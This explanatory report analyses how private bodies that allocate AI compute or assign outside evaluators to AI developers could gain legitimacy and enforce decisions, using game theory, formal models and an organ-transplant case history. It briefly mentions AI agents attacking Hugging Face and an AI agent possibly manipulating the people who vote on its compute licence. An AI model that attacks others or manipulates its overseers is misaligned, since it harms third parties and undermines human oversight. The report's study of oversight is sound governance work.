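# Legitimacy and enforcement of intermediary bodies that allocate AI compute or audit access

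## What an allocating body decides and where its power comes from

An allocating body is an organisation that stands between governments, AI developers and outside evaluators and decides who gets scarce computing power or who may inspect whose systems. It has no legal power of its own to make anyone comply. As of December 2026, no organisation assigns evaluators to the leading developers or rations computing power among them. So far there are only proposals, related institutions that do part of the job, and private deals, made hurriedly over a few months, about which outsiders get access.

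Compute is the specialised chips and data-centre time that developers (the companies and laboratories that build AI systems) use to train and run those systems. It is scarce partly because it is built in very large units. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips each. These cost so much to build that many developers rent from a cloud company, and workloads on this scale cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Few firms can offer machines on that scale. The most advanced developers either are such firms, as Google is, or have a close partnership with one, as OpenAI had with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon and Google.

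Audit access is permission for outside evaluators to examine a developer's non-public models, data or records, or to speak to its staff. Much of evaluators' work consists of giving a model questions or scenarios and studying its responses, either to learn what it can do or to catch bad behaviour (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Other evaluations look at the company's safety procedures. Anyone can do some of this work on a public product, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that this will not be enough, since developers use some systems only internally and withhold details that would help attackers. Anthropic adds in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive. Developers therefore have legitimate reasons to restrict access, but these are hard to distinguish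 from less legitimate ones.

Few people can do the work. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) counts "a handful of small third-party groups", mostly nonprofits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and Transluce. Some of these groups provide tiny teams of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a developer for a period and have access to some internal systems and staff. Six METR employees work inside Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six at OpenAI for four months.

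Requiring independence shrinks the pool of eligible evaluators further. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. But Accenture, the consultancy Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic and will be paid directly by it, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. Under this "auditee pays" arrangement, the company being examined chooses and pays its own auditor. Much of the appeal of an allocating body is that someone other than the company would choose the auditor.

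Willing developers are also scarce. Only four (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Brundage and colleagues write that when a developer does grant access, it usually does so through a bespoke contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and that it can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessment.

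### Grants, assignments and caps

A grant gives out compute that the body itself holds. The National AI Research Resource, for example, is a US programme that offers machine time to researchers. If such a programme awards a university group a month on a cluster and the group breaks the terms, an administrator can close the account and stop the work without the group's agreement. The body's power over a recipient depends on how much the recipient needs those particular machines. A university may rely on them entirely, while a company with its own data centres has almost no need for them.

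An assignment sends a particular evaluator to a particular developer. The allocating body does not control this access, because only the developer can admit an evaluator. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would admit Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which it had selected itself. If a private body had sent a fifth evaluator that OpenAI did not want, OpenAI could have refused to admit it. The evaluator can also decline, so an assignment needs the consent of both the developer and the evaluator, while a grant needs only the applicant's.

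A developer can also refuse access only in part, which is harder to deal with than outright refusal. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it selects the staff with whom Apollo may speak. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can see the company's internal messaging. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that standards for this kind of work do not exist yet. METR got much wider access at Anthropic, but its evaluators disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October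 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative, though they could freely publish their highest-level conclusions about risk. They added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the secret. An allocating body would have to decide whether such restrictions count as compliance, and it would depend for the facts on an evaluator who cannot always say what is missing.

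A cap limits compute that a developer already controls. The body asks the developer to leave its own machines idle or use them for something else. In the nearest recent example, a developer imposed the limit on itself. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a language model. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up some of the lost time.

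A private body that asked every leading developer for the same six weeks would have no account to close. The developers have already paid for their chips, each fears that the others will carry on, and any of them can refuse without immediate consequences. Amodei thinks only law can ensure widespread compliance. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese version of the same article, gives his two options for such a law. The law could limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable or, as he prefers, forbid training and deployment at given levels of capability until the matching safeguards are in place.

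A private cap may also get its members sued. In September 2026, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Days later, an antitrust suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of an illegal agreement (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs, four consumers, built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. The suit may well fail, but a company's lawyers will remember it the next time anyone proposes a joint limit.

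A grant differs from a cap in who controls the machines. A limit of ten thousand chips this year is the size of a grant if the allocating body owns the chips, and a cap if the developer owns them. Rented compute falls in between. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies already hold enough billing and technical data to work out roughly what type of job a customer is running, such as a large training run, and how much compute it has used. The companies could also cut the customer off. A cap on rented machines might therefore be almost as firm as a grant if the cloud company cooperates. A developer that owns its data centre would have to enforce the cap on itself.

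### Acceptance and consequences

Legitimacy here means that those affected by a body's decisions accept its right to make them, even when a decision goes against them. Enforcement means the consequences of refusing to comply. People often confuse the two, but a body can have either one without the other.

METR has a good deal of legitimacy but almost no enforcement power. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures". By early 2026 four rival companies were giving METR access to their most capable internal models. If a company had declined, METR could only have told the public. This access is limited evidence of legitimacy, since all four companies had agreed to take part. The real test is whether a leading developer would accept an evaluator it did not want because a body told it to, and nobody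 has yet seen METR or anyone else try this.

A company can have the power to enforce a decision without the legitimacy to make it. Suppose Google's cloud business decided on its own authority that a rival AI company was reckless and switched off its servers. The decision would take effect within the hour, but hardly anyone would think Google had the right to make it, because the two companies compete. Regulators in the United States and Britain were already looking into the ties between cloud companies and AI developers in 2024, as Heim and colleagues note.

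It also matters who accepts an allocating body. OpenAI and its four assessors were satisfied enough with their terms to sign them, but many safety researchers were dissatisfied because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September and the published terms gave less. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, praised the choice of partners but concluded that OpenAI had not met the commitment. An allocating body would face the same problem, because developers will most easily accept one that asks little of them, and such a body will not convince anyone else.

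### Where the power to enforce comes from

A developer obeys an allocating body when refusing would leave it worse off than obeying. Acceptance of the body can help somewhat, since it is embarrassing to defy a body that everyone respects. The body can also use what it holds itself, such as a signed contract or a stock of machines. Otherwise, it has to rely on the power of governments, funders, insurers, buyers or suppliers to give its decisions consequences.

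| Source of power | What refusal would cost | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A lawsuit, or publication of the breach | Assignments, once the developer has signed |
| Control of the resource | Loss of machine time | Grants |
| Funders | Loss of money for evaluators or research groups | Grants, and the evaluator's side of an assignment |
| Insurers | Dearer cover, or none | Assignments |
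| Buyers | Lost sales, above all to governments | Assignments |
| Suppliers | Loss of cloud service or chip deliveries | Caps, especially on rented compute |
| Government recognition | An audit that officials disregard | Assignments |
| Threat of law | Stricter rules that do bind | All three, and caps most of all |

Evaluators currently rely on contracts for their power. Anthropic has given up any right to block METR's publications and may ask for removals only in narrow categories such as customer data, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. In practice, the penalty under both deals is bad publicity. A contract does not bind a developer that never signs it, and Apollo's pilot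 ends after four months.

Donor money influences evaluators rather than developers. METR lists around $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026, and it does not accept compensation for assessing risk, so it is outside the auditee-pays arrangement. It still needs companies for access and for free use of their models. If the large donors agreed to fund only those evaluators who go where an allocating body sends them, the evaluators would probably go, but developers could still turn them away.

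Insurers and buyers can affect developers' revenue. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into procurement and to require frontier companies to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. They also point out that some insurers now exclude AI harms because the risks are new and poorly understood, and that audits could supply the missing data. These proposals are a plausible route to enforcement, but they are still recommendations, and there is little practice to judge them by.

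Suppliers have the most direct control over compute but little incentive to restrict it. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies restrict customers who break the rules, but doing so would lose the companies revenue. Chip makers are in the same position. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, disagrees with Amodei and Altman's view that the industry needs to slow down, and UA.News observes that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for Nvidia.

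Government recognition can give an evaluator standing while leaving developers free to ignore it. The US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing office, picked the data company Scale AI as its first independent evaluator. By the company's own account in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, developers could choose whether to be tested and then whether to share the results with the institute. A proposal in California would go much further and have officials assign the evaluators.

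Political scientists call the threat of law the "shadow of hierarchy". Companies make voluntary arrangements work because they expect government to step in if they don't. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI tied its November programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that six companies had signed in September, and that California sued OpenAI in the same week. ITPro interprets the programme as a response to political pressure. That is plausible, but the timing doesn't prove it, because OpenAI was also dealing with the public reaction to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and with a rival that had already promised to admit evaluators. The federal threat was weak in any case. NPR interpreted the accord as a signal that there would be no regulation for now, and CNBC reports that President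 Trump praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing".

### What the evidence can show

There is no allocating body among leading developers to observe, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, and each kind is incomplete in a different way. Theory can help identify when parties benefit from obeying and which allocations would fail because two parties would rather deal with each other, but it can't measure how much six idle weeks cost a particular company or how much that company fears losing its insurance.

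Case histories from other fields involve real stakes and cover long periods. In some of them, bodies without legal force decided who got a scarce good or who could inspect whom, and others complied. But a government often backed these bodies, directly or indirectly, and historians tend to write about the ones that lasted or failed spectacularly. Experiments can isolate a single change, such as no longer letting a company choose its own auditor, but the participants usually have far less to lose than a developer like Anthropic, which was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026.

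The access agreements of 2026 involve the right companies, but they are only a few months old, some of their terms are private, and in each of them the developer picked the evaluator. They are good evidence of what developers will concede to an evaluator they chose, but poor evidence of what they would accept from one they did not. The rules of the compute programmes now running are binding, but mostly on researchers who have no alternative. Law can establish whether a private body may make a decision without incurring liability, but a court ruling that a compute cap is lawful would not by itself make a developer comply with it.

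## Theory: why a developer would obey a body that cannot compel it

A developer might obey an allocating body because it accepts the body's right to decide, or because defiance would leave it worse off. Theories of legitimacy address the first reason, and game theory helps explain the second. The two overlap because someone has to penalize defiance, and insurers, officials and rival developers will do so more readily if they too accept the body's right to decide.

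### What makes a decision acceptable

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) brought together scattered research on how organisations win acceptance and identified three forms of legitimacy. An organisation has pragmatic legitimacy when people support it because it is useful to them. It has moral legitimacy when people judge that it does the right thing. It has cognitive legitimacy when people understand it so well, and take it so much for granted, that they hardly think of doing without it.

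An allocating body could win pragmatic legitimacy quickly by giving out machine time or a certificate that customers like, but it could lose that legitimacy just as quickly. A developer that joined for the certificate has little self-interest in accepting an evaluator who may find something embarrassing. Moral legitimacy can outlast a bad decision if the developer thinks the evaluator is competent and believes that its rivals get the same treatment. Cognitive legitimacy is the most durable. Scientists complain about journal referees, but they rarely deny that a journal may reject a paper, and they keep submitting. An allocating body for AI could not start with this kind of acceptance, because the work is too new.

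The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, in his work on the European Union, distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from giving the people affected a say, and output legitimacy comes from solving their problems. An allocating body would first have to decide who counts as affected. Its decisions burden developers, but the public bears much of the risk if an AI system does harm. Giving developers votes would make the body more acceptable to them and less acceptable to nearly everyone else. Output legitimacy is also difficult to establish for audits. A compute programme can be judged by the research it has supported, but the best result of an audit is preventing an accident, and it is hard to prove that the accident would otherwise have happened.

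Vivien Schmidt, who also studies the European Union, added the quality of the procedure in between, which she called throughput. It covers whether a body works openly and competently, listens to outsiders and answers for its decisions. She argued that good procedure cannot make up for poor results or for shutting people out, but that bad procedure discredits everything else. A new allocating body would have few results to show and no agreement on who should have a say in it, so people would focus mostly on its procedure. If it spared a friendly developer a difficult evaluator even once, other developers would have an excuse to refuse the evaluators assigned to them.

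In 2006 the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane asked when institutions such as the World Trade Organization have a right to rule, given that no world electorate chose them. Under their standard, an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states. It must also avoid committing serious injustices, provide benefits that feasible alternatives would not, keep to its own goals and procedures, and release enough information for outsiders to check and challenge its conduct. They thought the consent of states alone was not enough, because many states do not represent their people, and that global democracy was too much to require at present.

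A private allocating body would start without any government's consent, so by this standard its claim would be incomplete until democratic governments recognised it. It does better when compared with feasible alternatives, because the present alternative is the auditee-pays arrangement, not an ideal public regulator. Keeping to its own procedures may be harder, and it would fail on this criterion if it promised independent assignment and then quietly dropped every evaluator a developer disliked. Buchanan and Keohane's account also bears on enforcement, because people can have reason to support a legitimate institution even when they think a particular decision is wrong, so an insurer could back the body without re-examining every assignment.

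These theories are useful for working out who will object to a decision and on what grounds, but none of them predicts what a company will do with billions of dollars at stake.

### Intermediaries and the regulators behind them

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott and Levi-Faur, 2017) puts an intermediary at the centre of regulation, which people usually think of as a relationship between a regulator that makes a rule and a target that has to follow it. The intermediary may supply expertise, help the target carry out the rule, or monitor whether it does. The ANNALS (2017), which published the model, presents it as describing all regulation, including by private organisations.

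In AI, the regulator might be a government or a standards organisation, and the target would be a developer. The allocating body would choose an evaluator to inspect the developer, so there would be a chain of intermediaries between regulator and target. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal discuss such chains in *Enriching the RIT framework* and stress the importance of who selects the intermediaries. OpenAI's four assessors are intermediaries whom the target selected.

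Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal write in *Introducing regulatory intermediaries* that intermediaries draw on their own capabilities, authority and legitimacy. That may be enough for an intermediary that can report an uncooperative target to a regulator. An allocating body with no regulator behind it lacks that option, so it needs either much more authority of its own or another backer. Their model maps these relationships but does not specify how much backing is enough, which a little arithmetic can help estimate.

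### When obeying pays

Suppose a developer and an allocating body deal with each other over many periods, with a new decision in each. Let *g* be the developer's one-off gain from defiance, such as the commercial lead from going ahead with a training run that the body has asked it to postpone. Let *v* be what the developer gains each period from staying in the arrangement, after subtracting the routine costs of complying.

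A developer that defies the body gets *g* now and loses *v* in every later period. It cares less about later periods than about the present. If δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next period, then it values next period's loss at δ*v*, the following one at δ²*v*, and so on. The whole stream of losses is worth

δ*v* + δ²*v* + δ³*v* + … = δ*v*/(1 − δ).

A backer may also punish the defiance. If π is the chance that the backer acts and *S* is the penalty, the expected penalty is π*S*. The developer therefore obeys when

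*g* ≤ δ*v*/(1 − δ) + π*S*.

This is the usual condition for cooperation in a repeated game, with the backer's penalty added.

To illustrate with invented numbers, let *g* = 30, *v* = 5, δ = 0.8, π = 0.1 and *S* = 150. Staying in is worth 0.8 × 5/0.2 = 20, and the expected penalty is 0.1 × 150 = 15. The total of 35 is more than *g*, so the developer obeys. Without the backer, the total is only 20, so the developer defies.

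Now put the same developer in a race, where whoever is ahead this year may take most of the market. It gives much less weight to the future, so let δ fall to 0.5. Staying in is now worth only 5. Even with the backer the total is 5 + 15 = 20, and the developer defies. The same condition gives the backing that each developer would need before it obeyed:

| | Patient developer (δ = 0.8) | Racing developer (δ = 0.5) |
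|---|---|---|
| Value of staying in, with *v* = 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Chance of the backer acting that would secure obedience | About 7% | About 17% |
| *v* needed if there is no backer | 7.5 | 30 |

A race therefore makes an allocating body depend more on its backers. It also tends to raise *g*, which the illustration holds constant, because a few weeks' lead is worth more when rivals are close.

The condition assumes that others notice the defiance. If they notice it only four times in five, the patient developer's expected loss falls from 35 to 28, and the developer defies the body. This matters most for audits, where a partial refusal is hard to spot.

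### The threat of law and other backers

Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied voluntary agreements in European environmental policy and found that the threat of legislation made industry willing to regulate itself. This threat is the term π*S* in the compliance condition. It can work even if the government never passes a law, as long as companies think that it might and that the law would hurt them.

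Companies may not believe the threat. If the patient developer thinks the chance of action is 5% rather than 10%, the expected penalty falls to 7.5 and the total to 27.5, so it defies the body. Trump's praise for the companies' self-policing probably lowered π. Legislation is also slow. If the penalty would arrive two periods late, the patient developer values it at 15 × 0.8² = 9.6, for a total of 29.6, which is just too little to make it comply.

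Relying on this threat is somewhat circular. People often propose private bodies because legislatures are slow, divided or short of expertise, and developers have little reason to fear legislation from a legislature like that. The objection isn't always fatal, since a developer that sells in many countries faces several legislatures and only one has to act. But an allocating body cannot assume that developers will obey it for fear of legislation.

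A credible threat can also backfire. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer, 2012) describes an attempt to agree on a standard European freight container. A group of firms that combined road and rail transport reached a preliminary agreement in a technical committee in 1997. Their larger design would have held up to 33 of the pallets common in Europe, against 25 in the comparable international container. In 2003 the European Commission tried to help by proposing to recognise the design as an official standard and hinting that it might later subsidise the design or make it compulsory.

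The industry believed the hint, so road hauliers, barge operators and shipping companies that had ignored the committee now had a reason to fight over its work. The consensus collapsed, and the committee's parent organisation never held a vote. The opponents also took their case to the European Parliament and the Council of member states, both of which had to approve the proposal. The Parliament supported a narrower container that would fit into ships but could no longer carry the pallets properly. The Council dropped the matter, and the Commission withdrew its proposal in 2008.

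Meyer concludes that self-regulation often depends on a small group of like-minded firms, and that a threat of law breaks up the group by giving everyone else a reason to join. This is one case, and the agreement might have failed anyway, since it was still unfinished after six years when the Commission stepped in. Still, it shows that a serious threat also changes who argues about what the decision should be, whereas the compliance condition covers only whether a developer will obey a decision already made. Five developers might agree on a limit among themselves, but if a government offered to impose it on everybody, chip makers, cloud companies and smaller developers would all want a say. They would have a good claim to one, because a small group can agree easily but is hard to defend on grounds of input legitimacy.

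Backers need not be governments. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) discusses insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' checks before investing. One of its examples is commercial property, where insurers raised premiums in areas prone to natural disasters and owners responded with improvements such as new roofs. An insurer that adds 15 to a developer's premium every time it disobeys has the same effect in the condition as a government with a one-in-ten chance of imposing a penalty of 150, and the developer has less reason to doubt that the insurer will act. Insurers already play a similar role in backing the institute that American nuclear operators run for themselves.

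AI is harder to insure than roofs because, as Tomei and colleagues point out, insurers find opaque models difficult to assess, and many businesses may depend on the same model and suffer losses together. They do not claim that markets alone can protect the public.

Their paper also suggests a correction to the arithmetic. They value an uncertain investment by subtracting λσ from its expected return, where σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the outcomes vary, and λ is the investor's dislike of risk. In the illustration, a one-in-ten chance of losing 150 has a standard deviation of 45. The racing developer expects to gain 30 − 5 − 15 = 10 from defiance. If λ is 0.25, it subtracts 11.25 for the risk and obeys because the result is slightly below zero. A cautious company may therefore take a threat more seriously than π*S* implies. But Tomei and colleagues also think that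 λ is low during periods of AI hype, so developers in a race may not be very cautious.

### What expulsion costs, and who imposes it

The value of staying in depends on what a developer could get elsewhere. A university group with no other source of chips might have *v* = 20 in the illustration. If the group is patient, staying in would then be worth 80, and it would obey without any backer. *v* is small for a developer that has its own data centres or a cloud company as its partner.

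An audit gives a developer an outsider's assurance that its systems are safe, which it cannot produce itself. *v* is only the part of that assurance's value that the developer would lose by leaving the allocating body. OpenAI recruited four respected evaluators on its own, so it would lose only the extra trust that people place in an assigned evaluator over a chosen one. That trust could be worth a great deal if governments or insurers accepted only assigned evaluators, but *v* would then be large because of their requirement.

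An allocating body can expel a developer from its own scheme, but the penalty means little if evaluators go on working with the developer and other companies go on sharing machines with it. Evaluators may do so because they want to see the most capable models, and cloud companies because they want the revenue. If the patient developer expects them to relent after three periods, it expects to lose 4 + 3.2 + 2.56 = 9.76 instead of 20. The total with the backer is then under 25, so the developer does better by defying the body.

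Legitimacy can affect almost every term in the condition, though it has no symbol of its own. Evaluators and rivals are more likely to keep a defector out if they think the decision against it was fair. Ministers and insurers are more likely to act on the word of a body they respect, which raises π. Customers will pay more for that body's approval, which raises *v*. Defiance may also become less profitable if the developer's staff agree with the decision and resist working on the forbidden project. A body can also lower *g* by choosing assignments that no developer and evaluator would both prefer to bypass, as the American medical match tries to do with doctors and hospitals.

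These effects are plausible but limited. In the illustration, legitimacy would have to add another 10 for the racing developer to obey. If the forbidden training run were worth 300 instead of 30, the developer could sincerely respect the body and still defy it.

### A matchmaker that lives on fees

Two formal models from 2026 come close to describing an allocating body. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) starts with companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It builds on an earlier model by Tan, in which the fear of coming second can push a company to launch a system even when the expected damage makes the launch a bad bet. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region".

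Kapelko's matchmaker pairs companies that could gain from sharing compute, data or designs. It charges them a fee and spends the money on alignment research, which is research on making AI systems behave as intended. Because cooperation speeds up the companies and leaves less time for safety work, it sets the fee equal to the extra expected damage, making the fee a Pigouvian tax. Joining is voluntary, and companies use the matchmaker if its fee is lower than both the gain from the deal and the cost of finding and negotiating one on their own.

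Two companies that have already met might cut out the matchmaker next time and save half the fee each. Kapelko's answer is to exclude them from later deals. With fee *f*, *m* expected deals per period, a gain *a* to each company from a deal, and a weight γ on the next period, bypassing does not pay if

*f*/2 < *m*(*a* − *f*/2) × γ/(1 − γ).

This has the same form as the compliance condition without the backer. Kapelko thinks it holds easily. Suppose each company gains 10 from a deal, the fee is 2, there is one deal per period, and γ is 0.8. A company that bypasses the matchmaker saves 1, its half of the fee, and loses future deals worth 9 × 4 = 36.

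The margin is wide partly because the company has little to gain by disobeying, since it would only avoid a fee. If a body asked it to postpone a training run, *g* would be much larger, and nothing in the model suggests that the loss of future deals would outweigh it.

The loss from expulsion may also be smaller than Kapelko calculates. Kapelko treats companies as unable to profit from direct deals, but assumes only that arranging one costs more than some fraction of the joint gain. A direct deal is unprofitable only if arranging it costs more than the whole gain. If it costs the pair 4 in the example, each company still makes 8 without the matchmaker, compared with 9 through it. An expelled company then loses 1 per period instead of 9, unless the other companies refuse to deal with it directly.

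Enforcement therefore depends on the other companies. Kapelko expects them to cooperate in excluding a cheat because there are so few of them, and cites the diamond dealers of New York and the medieval Maghribi traders, who enforced bargains through their reputations in close-knit groups. Cheating is easier to see in a small group, but each company also gives up more by joining a boycott. In a group of five, it loses one of its four possible partners. Kapelko recognises a similar temptation when the matchmaker misbehaves, because a company that still profits from its deals has a reason to stay.

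Kapelko also assumes that developers are patient, with γ close to 1, because members of a small group can count on future deals. But the same companies might launch a dangerous system to avoid coming second, which suggests they may be less patient. If γ is 0.5 and direct deals remain possible, a developer in the example loses 1 by being expelled, which is no more than it saves on the fee.

Kapelko admits that government AI programmes could ignore the matchmaker, and that state money or promised protection from liability might draw companies away from it. The benefits are also uncertain. Kapelko proves that arranging more deals will not make the scheme work if too much of the fund goes to research that makes AI more capable. The right fee depends on the expected damage, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

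### A licence built into the chip

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) relies on hardware for enforcement. It models a deployed AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with some independence, such as allocating a city's electricity. People affected by the agent receive a special currency, which they spend to authorise or stop it. The mechanism takes the square root of each contribution, adds up the roots on each side, and squares each sum, so many small contributors can outweigh a rich one. Five supporters who give 4 each score (5 × 2)² = 100, while a single opponent who gives 36 scores 36, despite spending more than the supporters' combined 20.

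If support for the agent is broad enough and exceeds opposition by a set margin, and the agent has passed a separate safety check, the operator issues a digitally signed licence for a fixed amount of compute over a fixed period. The chip checks the signature and stops when the licence expires, without a network connection. A separately certified ceiling limits the amount, however popular the agent is. The agent must win a new licence each period.

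The chip takes *g* out of the compliance condition, because a developer that cannot exceed its budget has no gain to weigh against the penalty. This would be attractive for enforcing a cap, since an allocating body would have the same control over a developer's own machines that it has over a grant. Chandra and colleagues do not claim this much. They model a single agent and leave the division of compute among several to future work, and the hardware they rely on is still at the prototype stage. They also exclude general consumer chatbots, military systems and anything that could cause irreversible harm, so the model leaves out much of what worries people about the leading developers.

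It would not help much with assignments either. Chandra and colleagues distinguish facts that hardware can attest, such as which model ran and how much compute it used, from judgements that need an audit or something like a court, such as whether the model did harm. Whether a developer has been frank with its evaluator is a judgement of the second kind.

The voting gives the model a claim to input legitimacy, but Chandra and colleagues concede that a minimum level of support does not prove a decision legitimate, particularly if few people vote. They regard manipulation as the main unsolved problem, because a capable agent might persuade the people who vote on its licence.

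The licence also leaves open why a developer would accept chips that somebody else can lock. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a company will not adopt such a restriction as a product feature. They suggest that a regulator could require it, that a cooperative or a city could adopt it for an agent its own members use, or that a developer could use a reduced version as an internal control. To make the arrangement more attractive, they propose that a developer post a bond. Its liability for harm would be capped at the amount of the bond if it stays within its licence, and unlimited if it does not. This attracts developers only where courts or regulators would impose serious liability on those that refuse the licence, so the arrangement still depends on the threat of law.

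Chandra and colleagues regard whoever holds the signing key as the real governing authority. They mention a regulator, an independent escrow agent, or a group of representatives who must sign together as possible holders. An allocating body could hold the key itself, but only if chip makers built the lock, developers bought the locked chips, and somebody prevented them from buying unlocked ones.

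## Case histories of bodies that allocate scarce resources

Private organisations have been allocating scarce goods for decades. In the United States, a network run by private contractors decides the order in which patients are offered donated organs. Five non-profit registries around the world hand out blocks of internet addresses. The transplant network's rules are backed by Medicare, a federal insurance programme that few hospitals could survive without. The registries have little more than their contracts to enforce their rules, and the African registry has spent more than five years trying to take addresses back from a single member.

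### Organs for transplant in the United States

More than 100,000 Americans are waiting for an organ. SRTR, the national registry of transplant data, counted 16,989 deceased donors in 2024. Congress addressed the organ shortage in the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984, which banned the sale of organs and called for a national network to match donated organs with patients. The act required a private non-profit to run this Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network under a federal contract. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) won the first contract in 1986 and remained the sole operator for decades.

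The network's members include the transplant hospitals and several dozen regional non-profits called organ procurement organisations, which recover organs from the dead and get them to the hospitals. The network's board and committees, which include transplant professionals, patients and donor families, write the allocation rules.

When a donor becomes available, the procurement organisation enters the donor's details into UNOS's computer system, which removes incompatible patients and ranks the others in a "match run". Since 2023, the system has ranked lung patients by a single score out of 100. Patients can get up to 25 points for medical urgency, 25 for expected survival after the transplant, 25 for access (mostly for being a child), 15 for biological traits that make a match hard to find, and 10 for how easily the lungs can reach them. Other organs have their own formulas. The ranking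 runs in one direction only, unlike the medical residency match, in which doctors and hospitals rank each other. The procurement organisation offers the organ to the first patient's hospital and moves down the list whenever a hospital refuses.

A hospital that ignores the transplant network's rules could in principle lose its main source of income. Since 1986, federal law has required any hospital that performs transplants to belong to the network and follow its rules in order to receive Medicare or Medicaid payments. Medicare insures older and disabled people, as well as most patients with kidney failure whatever their age, and Medicaid insures the poor. The condition applies to the whole hospital, not just its transplant ward. Organ procurement organisations face a similar condition.

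The health department has limited this power since 1989, when it announced that hospitals could lose Medicare funding for breaking a network policy only if the health secretary had approved that policy. A regulation that took effect in 2000 kept the approval requirement. The network has to enforce unapproved policies through its own measures. A committee of members reviews suspected breaches, and the network can warn a member, put it on probation or publicly declare that it is not in good standing.

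In the compliance condition from repeated-game theory, Medicare gives the network a huge penalty *S*, but the chance π that anyone will impose it is tiny because expelling a hospital would also harm its patients. If expulsion would cost a hospital $500 million and a single improper transplant had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to it, the expected penalty would be only $500. The threat is strong enough to make hospitals join, but it has little effect on decisions about an individual kidney.

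#### Skipping patients

Procurement organisations hold the donated organs and can skip patients on the list that the match run produces, a practice called allocation out of sequence. They have skipped many more patients in recent years. Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025), a law firm's summary of research in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, reports that kidney transplants allocated this way rose from 342 in 2020, or 2% of those from deceased donors, to 2,927 in 2023, or 16%. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* puts the share for transplants of all organs from deceased donors at 19% in 2024, about six times the share a few years earlier. The true figures may be higher. The preprint *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation* found that the codes procurement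 organisations enter hide some of these cases.

Kidneys deteriorate while hospitals consider them, and surgeons turn down many that look doubtful. After hundreds of failed offers, skipping patients to reach a hospital that accepts difficult kidneys may be better than discarding the organ. But procurement organisations now leave the list much earlier. *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026) discusses a study of 15,602 kidneys in which the median position where they left the list fell from 393 to 28. It is not clear that a kidney refused for only 27 patients would otherwise be discarded.

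It is also unclear whether the practice saves organs. Hooper Lundy reports that the proportion of discarded kidneys rose by 6.8% between 2020 and 2023, while out-of-sequence transplants were multiplying. But the number of deceased donors was also growing fast, and many of the extra organs may have been harder to place, so waste might have risen even more without the practice. The evidence that the benefits are uneven is stronger. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* study found socioeconomic disparities in who received the kidneys, and ConsultantLive reports research on livers that found a small group of hospitals gained while others lost out.

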